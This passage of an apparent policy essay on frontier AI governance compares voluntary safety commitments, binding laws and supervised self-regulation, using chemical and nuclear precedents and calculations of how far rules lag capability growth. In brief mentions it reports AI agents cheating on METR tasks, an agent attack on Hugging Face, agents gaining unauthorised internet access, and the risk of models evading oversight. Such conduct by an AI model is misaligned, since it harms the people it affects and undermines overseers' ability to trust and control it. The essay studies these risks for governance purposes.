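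The cases prove that companies sometimes break or stretch their promises, but they don't show how often this happens, because public cases are a biased sample here too. A list of every major release since July 2023, with the number of days between launch and safety report, would be a much better measure. One researcher could probably compile it in a few weeks, since nearly all the dates are public.

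### How to measure what a promise changes

Even if companies kept every promise, that would not show what they would have done without making them. Asking a random half of the companies to sign a pledge and comparing them with the rest would work badly at the frontier, where there are only about ten companies and they watch one another closely. If five signed, the other five might copy them or take advantage of their caution.

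Assigning practices at random would be more practical than assigning companies. Before the next pledge, a government could list 45 safety measures, such as testing each model for a fixed number of days before release or requiring two people to approve any copy of the weights. It would sort them into groups of similar cost and draw lots within each group to decide how each measure is treated. Companies would promise to carry out 30 of the measures and let outside auditors check 15 of those and publish the results. The remaining 15 would stay out of the pledge. Companies could still adopt these, so nobody would have to give up a precaution for the study.

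Evaluators would record which of the 45 measures each company followed before it saw the list and which it followed a year later. They would need confidential access to internal records so that undisclosed compliance was no longer scored as zero. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes third-party assessments of safety and security practices at leading AI companies, and the teams doing those assessments could also collect the data for this study.

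Suppose companies follow 40% of the measures in each of three groups at the start. A year later they follow 50% of the measures they didn't pledge, 60% of those they pledged without an audit and 75% of those they pledged with one. An ordinary compliance study would report only the 60% and 75%. Comparing all three groups would show that adoption rose 10 percentage points without a pledge, that the pledge added another 10 and that the audit added 15 more.

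With ten companies, each group would produce only 150 judgements, so the study would detect a large effect, but a difference of 10 points could still be due to chance. Companies might also move staff from the other measures to the promised ones, which would make the promise look more effective than it was. Evaluators could check for this by looking at whether companies abandoned any measures they had followed at the start.

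The results for expensive measures would matter most for judging the three positions. If companies adopt those measures because they promised to, the case for voluntary commitments becomes much stronger. If they adopt them only under audit, supervision is causing the adoption. If companies in all three groups adopt the cheap measures and skip the expensive ones, neither a promise nor a published audit is enough, and a legal duty with a penalty would be the natural next step.

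## What voluntary programmes achieved in other industries

About ten companies build frontier AI, and their first joint promises date from 2023, so the best evidence on what such promises achieve comes from industries with a longer record. American nuclear operators set up their own inspectors after an accident, an example that people who want voluntary commitments before law can cite. People who want binding rules can cite the chemical industry, where companies that promised to pollute less did no better than those that made no promise. Supporters of supervised self-regulation can use both cases, because a government regulator backed up the nuclear inspectors and nobody checked the chemical companies.

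### Selection effects

A *selection effect* is a misleading comparison that arises because those who join a programme already differed from those who did not. Suppose careful companies cut their pollution by 30% a year and careless ones by 10%, whether or not they join a programme. If only the careful companies join, members cut pollution by 20 percentage points a year more than non-members, although the programme changed nothing. If only the careless ones join, perhaps because they need the good publicity, the same programme seems to do harm. Even a programme that helps, by getting careless members to cut 15% instead of 10%, can look harmful because its members still trail non-members by 15 points.

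Researchers have two main remedies. They can follow each company over time to see whether its progress changes after it joins, or they can look for an *instrumental variable*, something that makes a company more likely to join but does not otherwise affect its pollution. Neither is possible with the compliance scores for AI companies, which cover only companies that had signed.

### Responsible Care

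In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In October 1989 the industry's American trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to join. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies.

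The codes specified what companies should organise but not how much they should achieve. Each company set its own targets, graded its own progress once a year and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the association. In its first decade the association expelled nobody for falling short, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". AI safety frameworks have a similar design.

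King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with non-members at 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They could do this because federal law makes plants report their toxic emissions whether or not they belong to a programme. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, estimated how much each plant would be expected to emit given its size and products, and measured how quickly companies improved against that estimate.

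Companies that polluted heavily for their sector were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but that test was weak because few companies joined or left after 1990. They found no benefit from membership with either method.

The industry's toxic emissions nevertheless fell by nearly half over the period. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. If so, comparing the two groups understates the programme's effect on the whole industry. But Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, which could also explain the pattern.

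A later study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), dealt with selection more thoroughly. It followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and used instrumental variables based partly on the other plants a company owned. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, illustrates this with Dow Chemical. Local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey may lead Dow to join, which makes its plant in Louisiana a member too. The pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to clean up in Louisiana, so any change there should come from membership. The method fails if Dow develops a cleaner process for New Jersey and then uses it everywhere.

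Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of that decline. The exact figure is uncertain. The draft used a smaller sample and measured pollution per employee. It found no average effect in its main results, and an increase of 7% to 9% in only some versions of the analysis. Neither the draft nor the published paper found that membership reduced pollution on average.

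Membership in a voluntary programme could make a company less careful by protecting it from blame. A member of a respected programme can tell a court or a journalist that it followed accepted practice, which King and Lenox call a "smoke screen". This defence works only while outsiders cannot see how members perform.

The record on accidents is much better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3%. A second method, which matches members with similar non-members, gave an estimate of only 0.66, which would be a fall of about 15% from the same starting point. Even the smaller estimate is worth $180 million a year in avoided losses.

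One likely reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and kills its own workers, while routine emissions mostly harm other people. Voluntary programmes may therefore work better when a company needs help protecting itself than when it has to pay to protect strangers. For AI, this suggests that voluntary commitments will do more to make products reliable than to protect against an engineered pandemic.

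The association later accepted that members needed outside checks. According to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, third-party certification became compulsory for every member in 2005. Andrew King says in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that his research with Lenox directly helped improve the programme.

### The 33/50 programme

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started its first voluntary programme in 1991. It asked companies to help cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. Companies chose their own targets, could leave at any time and faced no penalty for missing them. Of 10,167 eligible companies, 1,294 joined.

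Releases had halved by 1994, a year early. In *The Final Record* of the programme, EPA (1999) credited this mainly to the participants, whose releases fell by 64% between 1988 and 1995. Those of non-participants fell by 40%. The agency's own data give a less flattering picture once the years before the programme are separated out:

| | Participants | Non-participants |
|---|---|---|
| Releases in 1988, million pounds | 935 | 562 |
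| Releases in 1990, million pounds | 743 | 522 |
| Releases in 1995, million pounds | 338 | 335 |
| Average fall per year, 1988–90 | 10.8% | 3.6% |
| Average fall per year, 1990–95 | 14.6% | 8.5% |

Before the EPA invited anyone to join, future participants were already cutting releases about 7 percentage points a year faster than non-participants. Afterwards the gap was about 6 points, because both groups sped up and non-participants sped up slightly more. Two years is a short period for establishing a trend, but there is no sign in these figures that joining caused the gap.

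The pledges have a similar problem, because companies had made many of the promised cuts before they pledged them. Of the 779 companies whose pledges the EPA could measure, 593 (76%) kept them. These 593 had promised to cut 316 million pounds from the 1988 level, but by 1990, before they made their pledges, they had already cut 149 million pounds, 47% of that total. In 1994, while the programme was still running, *Toxic Substances*, a report by the government's auditors at GAO, warned that 40% of the reductions so far had come before the programme existed and that non-participants had reported 26% of the reductions.

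Economists have since disagreed about how much of the fall the programme caused. *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program* (Khanna and Damon, 1999) corrected for the fact that firms chose whether to join, and found a statistically significant reduction in the chemical industry between 1991 and 1993. *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2007) covered 19 industry groups and attributed the decline to a trend unrelated to the programme.

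Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, allowed for such trends and still estimated that joining cut releases by more than 45% of their 1990 level, compared with less than 19% in Khanna and Damon's study. Between 70% and 85% of the effect came in 1992, the first full year. That is quick for companies that may have had to redesign production, so some may have joined because they had already planned cuts. A statistical correction can easily miss unpublished plans.

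Studies of individual plants have not resolved the dispute. *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011) examined 2,034 plants whose parent companies had all joined the 33/50 programme. Plants that also committed themselves did no better than those that did not. *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Bi and Khanna, 2012) found faster reductions among participants. Both findings could be right, since a company's promise may affect all its plants, including those that made no commitment of their own.

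There is better evidence that companies changed how they worked. *How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution* (McGuire, Hoang and Prakash, 2017) found that participants were 9% to 35% more likely to adopt various methods of reducing pollution while the programme ran. The changes that lasted after 1995 were mostly in waste treatment, the method the EPA liked least. Participants did not keep up their higher rate of waste prevention, which the agency had most wanted to encourage.

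The 33/50 programme probably caused somewhere between none and a substantial minority of the fall. Richard Morgenstern and William Pizer compared it with energy and climate programmes in the United States, Europe and Japan in an extract from their book, published in Resources (2007). They found effects between zero and 28%, with most of the energy programmes near 5%. They concluded that voluntary programmes are useful where a law lacks support or will take a long time, but hard to defend where the public wants "major changes in behavior".

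### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American utilities then founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) on the recommendation of a panel set up by President Jimmy Carter, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Every American utility with a nuclear plant now belongs to INPO.

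INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The inspectors, many of them experienced operators, watch the staff at work and examine operations, maintenance, training and management. INPO then grades the plant but does not publish the grade. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's standard study of the institute, describes how INPO's president showed the grades to a room full of the utilities' chief executives, so an executive whose plant did badly had to face others whose businesses that plant endangered.

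The industry's mutual insurer considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums, and the blogger Devanney argues that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance. A federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, requires all operators to contribute if an accident at any plant costs more than that plant's insurance covers. Reddy, who writes about insurance for AI, points out that this gives each operator a financial interest in the safety of all the others.

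The power of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to close a plant backs up INPO's programme. INPO normally keeps its findings to itself, but by the time King and Lenox wrote, it had twice given an assessment to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". A utility that ignored its peers knew that they could involve the NRC.

The United States has had no nuclear accident comparable to Three Mile Island since 1979, and Rees credited INPO with greatly reducing the risk. But this is weaker evidence than the chemical studies provide, because every utility joined, leaving no comparison group. The NRC also tightened its rules after the accident. INPO's Jeff Place gives most of the credit to the utilities' own staff (American Nuclear Society, *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*, 2026).

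INPO may also depend on a stable membership. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reported that several nuclear start-ups were reluctant to join. A utility that has been inspected for decades has little reason to leave, but a start-up in a hurry may see membership mainly as a burden.

### The threat of a law

Companies may regulate themselves to avoid stricter laws. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their model, companies first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Citizens then decide whether to pay for a campaign for a stricter law, and do so only if they expect to gain more than they spend. The companies therefore cut just enough pollution that the campaign isn't worth paying for.

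A simplified example shows how much voluntary cuts depend on the credibility of the threat. Suppose a law would force an industry to cut 50 units of pollution, each worth $1 million to citizens, and campaigning for it costs $20 million. If the campaign is certain to succeed, the companies have to cut 30 units themselves to make it not worthwhile, since the law would then add only 20 units, worth $20 million. Halving the chance of success to 50% reduces the necessary cut by two thirds, to 10 units, because half of the remaining 40 is again 20. If the chance is 40% or less, the companies can do nothing.

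The evidence from 33/50 partly fits the theory. Innes and Sam found that companies were more likely to join, and released less, in states with more members of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that lobbies for stricter laws. At the sample average, 10% higher membership was associated with roughly 3% lower releases. Participants also received fewer inspections, and by 1995 were 44% less likely to face enforcement action, although the EPA had said that joining would bring no such relief. Rewards like this can attract companies to a programme, but they are dangerous if its members are no cleaner than other companies. A law that protected certified AI developers from lawsuits would be dangerous in the same way if those developers were no safer than others.

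The theory also implies that studies comparing members with non-members miss part of the effect. A new law would bind both groups, so the threat of one gives both a reason to improve.

### Which of these conditions hold for AI

The programmes differed in four conditions that could explain their results:

| Condition | Responsible Care before 2005 | 33/50 | INPO | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
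| Credible threat of law or enforcement | Some | Some | Strong | Strong in some places, weak in Washington |
| Outside inspection | None | Compulsory emissions data, but no inspection of pledges | Regular | Starting, mostly by invitation |
| Sanctions | None in practice | None | Insurance, peers and the NRC | None in the pledges themselves |
| Shared reputation | Strong | Weak | Strong, with shared liability | Partial |

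AI companies face a real threat of regulation in Europe, California and New York, but a weaker one from the US federal government, because the president opposes strict rules. OpenAI's proposal to stop states from setting their own rules would remove much of the remaining threat in the United States, unless the federal law that replaced them could easily be made stricter. Supporters of voluntary commitments therefore have a reason to oppose such a ban, because voluntary commitments work best when states can still regulate.

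Inspection is improving as evaluators such as METR gain access and the Joint Commitment's deadlines approach. But a company that invites an evaluator can usually end the arrangement, which a utility could hardly do with INPO.

The AI industry's voluntary programmes fall furthest short on sanctions. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's nearest equivalent to INPO, has no legal authority, compulsory membership or government oversight, as Lawfare points out. The standards authority that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI plan to launch has no announced enforcement powers. Even *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, which draws hopeful lessons from nuclear power and aviation, addresses two of its seven recommendations to national regulators.

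Sanctions do not require a new licensing agency. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary commitments can have force even without mandatory regulation, and that developers of the most capable models owe the public a wider duty of care. One of RAND's models for AI security is a government programme that authorises developers for federal use, so a careless company could lose government customers. Reddy's comparison suggests a third route, in which AI companies would share liability for one another's disasters. No such arrangement exists at present, and OpenAI's rivals did not have to pay for the attack on Hugging Face.

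Shared reputation is harder to judge. An attack by one company's AI agents can make people distrust all AI, as the Bhopal disaster made them distrust the whole chemical industry. But Anthropic sells itself as more careful than its rivals and may gain customers when one of them has an accident. American utilities had much less to gain from each other's accidents, because regulation limited competition between them. Responsible Care also shows that a shared reputation is not enough. An industry that mainly fears for its image can spend its money on public relations rather than on safety, and King and Lenox thought this was one reason why it had disappointed.

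The planned standards authority could provide better evidence about AI, but only if somebody collects data before it opens. Every frontier developer, member or not, would need to report the same events, such as each time an agent gains unauthorised access to the internet. Without the earlier data, the authority could take credit for improvements that were already under way, as the EPA did. A voluntary authority may be enough if members improve under inspection alone. If they improve only once an insurer, a customer or a regulator can punish them, the nuclear industry's success is an argument for backing the authority with a regulator.

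## How far laws and promises lag behind capabilities

All sides in this debate agree that AI improves faster than legislatures pass laws, but they disagree about the size of the *pace gap*, which is how much AI capability grows between when people recognise a risk and when a measure against it takes effect. People who want to start with voluntary commitments expect laws to be out of date by the time they take effect. People who want binding rules reply that voluntary commitments also come late, and that legislatures should start sooner because they are slow. Supporters of supervised self-regulation want Congress to legislate once and leave an industry body to keep the tests current.

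### How fast AI is improving

The best-known measure is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI agent completes half the time. A task's length is how long it takes a human expert; the agent is usually several times faster. METR gives each agent more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to do most of them while being timed. It then fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

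Using its original set of tasks, METR (2026) found that the longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Growth has since sped up. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that, as of October 2026, METR's fit for models since 2023 gave a doubling time of about 129 days (95% confidence interval: 104 to 158 days).

The horizon of any one model is much less certain. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. It had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, according to the technology news site eWEEK (2026).

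The pace gap depends on how fast time horizons grow, and that growth rate is more robust than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

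The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale is arbitrary, because Epoch assigned 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. As the website Globaia explains, a score means something only when compared with another model's. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Models without that feature improved by 6 points a year.

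A line rising 14 points a year from the first of those models, o1-mini, would reach about 167 in November 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 that month, five points above the previous record. That score is about six months ahead of the line, although they caution that it is one data point.

The index's straight-line rise is compatible with the time horizon's exponential growth. The time horizon doubles every 129 days, or 2.8 times a year, so five index points correspond very roughly to one doubling.

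Both rates may already be too low for at least one company. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found in its November assessment that Anthropic had progressed about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI doing AI research. It also wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted was open to several interpretations.

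### How long the laws took

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act contained no duties for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later. The European Parliament added duties for such models to its version in June 2023, negotiators settled the text that December, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, 51 months after the proposal. The Commission could not fine companies for breaking them until August 2026, and models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

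Even the code of practice, the flexible part of the system that explains how developers can meet their duties, was late. The Act called for it by 2 May 2025, but the final version came out on 10 July. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, by up to 16 months. The proposal did not change the starting date for the rules on general-purpose models.

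California moved faster, but only on its second attempt. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a stricter bill than the current law, SB 53, in February 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, partly because it used size and cost to decide which models to cover and could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous. Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 and in July added the duty to publish a safety framework. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

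The framework duty therefore went from a draft to a legal requirement in less than six months. That was possible because legislators knew from the argument over SB 1047 what the governor would reject, and could copy frameworks that a dozen companies had already written. Voluntary commitments probably shortened the delay in this case, as supporters of the "race to the top" would expect.

### How long the promises took

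METR introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. The Seoul commitments followed in May 2024 and gave companies about nine months to publish their own. Mistral and Z.ai had still not done so after two years.

A framework is only a plan, so the delay between a dangerous ability and working safeguards matters more. The shortest known delay is zero, since Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards already active.

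If the repairs to Astra's safeguards worked, OpenAI's delay was 55 days. The company concluded on 7 August 2026 that the model might have reached the critical level for hacking, and it resumed training with the repaired safeguards on 1 October.

Automated AI research has taken longer, partly because people disagreed about when it began. METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold by 15 July 2026. At the start of November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically faster progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra thought it already had. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment and relied on the public version. On 10 November, 118 days after the date METR had examined, Anthropic agreed that it had met the threshold.

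### Calculating the pace gap

If capability doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) during a delay of *L* months. For example, if capability doubles every six months, it doubles four times during a 24-month delay, a 16-fold increase.

The table applies the formula to real delays, using METR's doubling time of 129 days. The last column gives the measured rise in the best score on Epoch's index over each delay, which does not depend on the formula.

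| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Delay in days | Growth in time horizon | Rise in index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties on general-purpose models | Parliament backs them, June 2023 | They apply, August 2025 | 780 | 66-fold | 21 points |
| EU fines for breaking those duties | Same | Power to fine, August 2026 | 1,145 | 470-fold | 36 points |
| California, both bills | SB 1047 introduced, February 2024 | SB 53 in effect, January 2026 | 694 | 42-fold | 29 points |
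| California, SB 53 only | Introduced, January 2025 | Same | 359 | 7-fold | 12 points |
| Seoul frameworks, on time | Promise, May 2024 | Deadline, February 2025 | 265 | 4-fold | 14 points |
| Seoul frameworks, Mistral and Z.ai | Same | None by June 2026 | Over 740 | Over 50-fold | Over 32 points |
| Outside evaluators under the Joint Commitment | OpenAI discovers the Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | Deadline, December 2026 | 164 | 2.4-fold | 12 points so far |

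Voluntary commitments have the shortest delays, but the fastest law took only about three months longer than the Seoul deadline allowed. Delays vary much more among the commitments and among the laws. Mistral still has no framework, and its delay is already longer than those of California's two bills combined. The slowest signatory therefore determines how long a voluntary commitment takes, unless the slow signatories don't matter. Mistral scores well below the leaders on Epoch's index, so its delay is less serious than the same delay at OpenAI would be.

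The length of the delay also depends on the starting date. The EU's delay is 780 days from the Parliament's vote but more than 1,500 from the original proposal. The Joint Commitment's delay would be months longer if counted from when OpenAI employees warned about monitoring.

Small errors in the doubling time have large effects because it is in the exponent. Over California's 694 days, the ends of METR's confidence interval give 21-fold and 102-fold growth. An acceleration has an even larger effect. If time horizons were now growing twice as fast, they would grow 47-fold instead of 7-fold in the time SB 53 took. With METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for Anthropic's speed-up, that growth would be between 12-fold and more than 300-fold. None of these numbers is reliable enough to plan around, but they show how quickly a tolerable delay could become too long.

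Faster AI research would affect laws and promises differently. Cotra reasons that progress comes from computing power as well as new algorithms, so doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so their own work must speed up by about the square of that, or four to nine times. Because good ideas get harder to find, Cotra estimates that the speedup needed today is about ten times, close to the roughly 12 times that Anthropic's staff informally reported.

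If the same tools make safety researchers even a few times faster, companies could develop safeguards more quickly as the danger grows, while a legislature that needs a year for hearings and votes would still need a year. This difference in speed is a better argument for voluntary action than the delays so far, provided companies use the tools for safety and give their researchers enough computing power.

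### What a 42-fold gap does not mean

METR measures time horizons on tasks that are mainly about software and have clear instructions and automatic scoring, so a 42-fold longer horizon does not make AI 42 times as dangerous. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all the tasks people pay for. A model's debugging results are weak evidence about whether it can help someone grow a virus, which also requires equipment, materials and practical skill.

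Equal multiples of time horizon do not mean equal progress, even on METR's own tasks. The statistician Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that 2-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Progress from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A pace gap of a given size is less alarming if it falls mostly in the 3-to-30-minute range than if it falls between 30 minutes and 5 hours.

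Risk can also rise in steps. Suppose a useful cyberattack takes an expert six hours. A model whose time horizon doubles four times, from one minute to 16, remains nearly harmless as an attacker, but a single doubling from four hours to eight may make it dangerous. Attackers may not need a 50% success rate, because they can try again. With a 5% chance on each independent attempt, an attacker who tries 100 times would succeed at least once 99% of the time. But attempts are often not independent. On tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, so repetition would help only with the last group.

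Progress in ordinary work may be slower than either benchmark suggests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, November 2026) compared forecasts based on benchmarks with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own research. The best model on 1 September was forecast to have a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. OpenAI's central estimate for real tasks was about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted.

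If horizons on real work double only once a year, California's delay allowed less than fourfold growth. Naam's argument also has a gap, because Anthropic has not published comparable figures and may be ahead of both companies. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including Anthropic's best public one, on real tasks from Epoch's staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. This supports Naam's view of how capable models are, but a single round of tests cannot show how fast their abilities are growing.

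The size of the gap also does not show how well a law works once it applies. The EU's duties cover models released in 2026 as well as those released in 2023. Once a law applies, it falls behind only if its tests stay fixed. The EU's code avoids part of this problem by requiring developers to define, for each new model, at least one level of risk that the model has not yet reached.

The calculation is too optimistic in one respect, because it covers only the best models, and dangerous abilities spread to others. Once developers publish a security fix, an attacker can study it to find the flaw it repairs, then target users who haven't installed it. Until recently this took great skill or special access to a frontier model. Epoch gave the task to GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, and it built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, though it could not do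 the same to Chrome.

The test came about seven months after Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview. The two models are probably not equally capable, but seven months is a rough guide to how long such a restriction can help. A law that took effect a year after the restriction would have to cover anyone who could download a model, as well as a few large companies.

### Why promises lag too

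Companies can publish a new promise in a day, so their delays need a different explanation from those of a legislature.

One cause of the lag is the way companies measure capabilities. Seven of the twelve frameworks METR reviewed in December 2025 included a plan to bring out a model's full abilities during tests. Without such a plan, a company may miss a dangerous ability until a customer finds it. Companies also use different baselines. OpenAI asks how much more a novice could do with the model than with the tools of 2021, while Google DeepMind compares the model with a world without generative AI. Both baselines are sensible, because a company that compared each model only with the previous one could approve a series of small steps that add up to a dangerous change.

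Measuring AI capabilities takes longer as models improve, because the test tasks get longer. A 100-hour task takes a person two and a half working weeks, and METR needs several people to finish it to get a reliable estimate of how long it takes. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded that the abilities that matter for automating AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. An if-then commitment loses much of its value if nobody can tell whether its condition has been met.

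Some frameworks put off testing for dangerous abilities. The coding company Magic, for example, promised to develop detailed tests before it deployed frontier coding models. A company can publish a promise like this quickly, but the promise provides protection only once the tests exist.

Safeguards also require research, and promising a safeguard does not make the research go faster. Anthropic gave up its duty to pause partly because it might be unable to meet the highest security requirements alone. A company that waits for the research falls behind its rivals, so each has a reason to let another be the first to wait. OpenAI and Google DeepMind addressed this concern in their frameworks by making some requirements depend on what competitors do.

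As a result, safety measures often come in response to incidents. OpenAI extended its monitoring after the Hugging Face attack, and six companies signed the Joint Commitment 71 days after OpenAI discovered the attack. That was a quick response, but it followed the harm. Supporters of supervised self-regulation can fairly argue that an outside body could revise standards on a fixed schedule, without waiting for an accident, but that body would face the same problems with measurement and research.

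### Knowledge and power

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem, now called the *Collingridge dilemma*, that makes technology hard to control whether people act early or late. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

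The *pacing problem*, a term associated with the American law professor Gary Marchant, is that technology changes faster than the law. A 2011 book that Marchant edited with two colleagues attributes the problem to many laws' assumption that technology stands still and to legislatures, agencies and courts becoming slower to adapt.

Faster legislation would reduce the pacing problem, but it could make the Collingridge dilemma worse if legislators acted before anyone understood the danger. Amodei cited the dilemma to explain why Anthropic had at first supported only disclosure laws. By June 2026 he feared that even governments' new willingness to act was "at least a year out of step" with AI. At METR's doubling time, the length of tasks AI can complete grows sevenfold in a year.

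The EU experienced both problems. A faster Parliament could have passed the original proposal in 2022, but that law would have had no duties for general-purpose models, because few legislators were thinking about them. The slow process let negotiators add those duties after ChatGPT appeared. Part of the 51-month delay gave legislators time to learn what the law needed to cover, while the 20 months between the political agreement and the duties taking effect mostly gave companies and officials time to prepare.

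Governments now know that the danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks is real, and large companies already depend on the models. Biological weapons are a harder case because Anthropic's long laboratory trial had ambiguous results. An attack could happen before the evidence is conclusive. A reasonable legislator might require strict tests for hacking now, but for biology might first create the power to act and then write the tests as evidence arrives.

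### The order of June 2026

Governments can also act very quickly. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to an analysis in Lawfare. Anthropic had released one of them, Claude Fable 5, then its highest scorer on Epoch's index, three days earlier. The company restored both models on 1 July. No promise described so far has led a company to withdraw a released model that quickly.

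The department could act at once because Congress had already given it power over exports, mainly through a 2018 statute that predates GPT-2. A law's age is therefore a poor guide to whether it can deal with new technology. A statute that gives officials a broad power can remain useful through many generations of AI, while one that prescribes a particular test may be out of date within a year.

Critics can reply that the order was fast because officials skipped a difficult step. The administration published no criteria for which models to withdraw or when to allow them back. Without criteria, developers could not prepare safeguards that would meet the government's standard, and outsiders could not check whether it would treat a rival's model the same way. An executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement, but the Lawfare analysis described the result as a licensing system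 in practice.

This objection is strong, but it concerns how officials used the power, and they could have published criteria beforehand. Congress could require an agency to publish criteria, revise them every few months and explain each emergency order within days. The first such law might take two years to pass. After that, the delay in responding to each new danger would depend on the agency's evaluators. They would face the same difficulties as the companies' testers but could act without waiting for competitors.

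A dated record for each serious risk would settle most of the disagreement. It would list when an evaluator first found the ability, when the company acknowledged it, when safeguards passed an outside test, when a legal duty took effect, and any harm in between. For automated AI research, the first two dates are roughly 15 July and 10 November 2026. If outside reviewers accept Anthropic's safeguards when its next Risk Report appears in February 2027, the company's promise will have produced protection about seven months after the ability was found. If the reviewers reject the safeguards and Anthropic continues, the remaining delay will depend on how soon a government can require the company to stop.

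## What binding rules have changed so far

Supporters of binding rules expect companies to be more careful once they can lose money or a product for breaking a promise. People who would start with voluntary commitments expect the law to add mostly paperwork, because it requires much of what companies already do. Supporters of supervised self-regulation think a statute works only if someone with technical knowledge checks compliance. The laws written for frontier AI are too new to settle the disagreement. So far, older and more general laws have had a more visible effect on frontier developers.

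### How California made safety frameworks enforceable

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (*SB 53*, 2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties apply to developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework on ten topics, including their capability thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors, and the risk that a model used internally will evade oversight.

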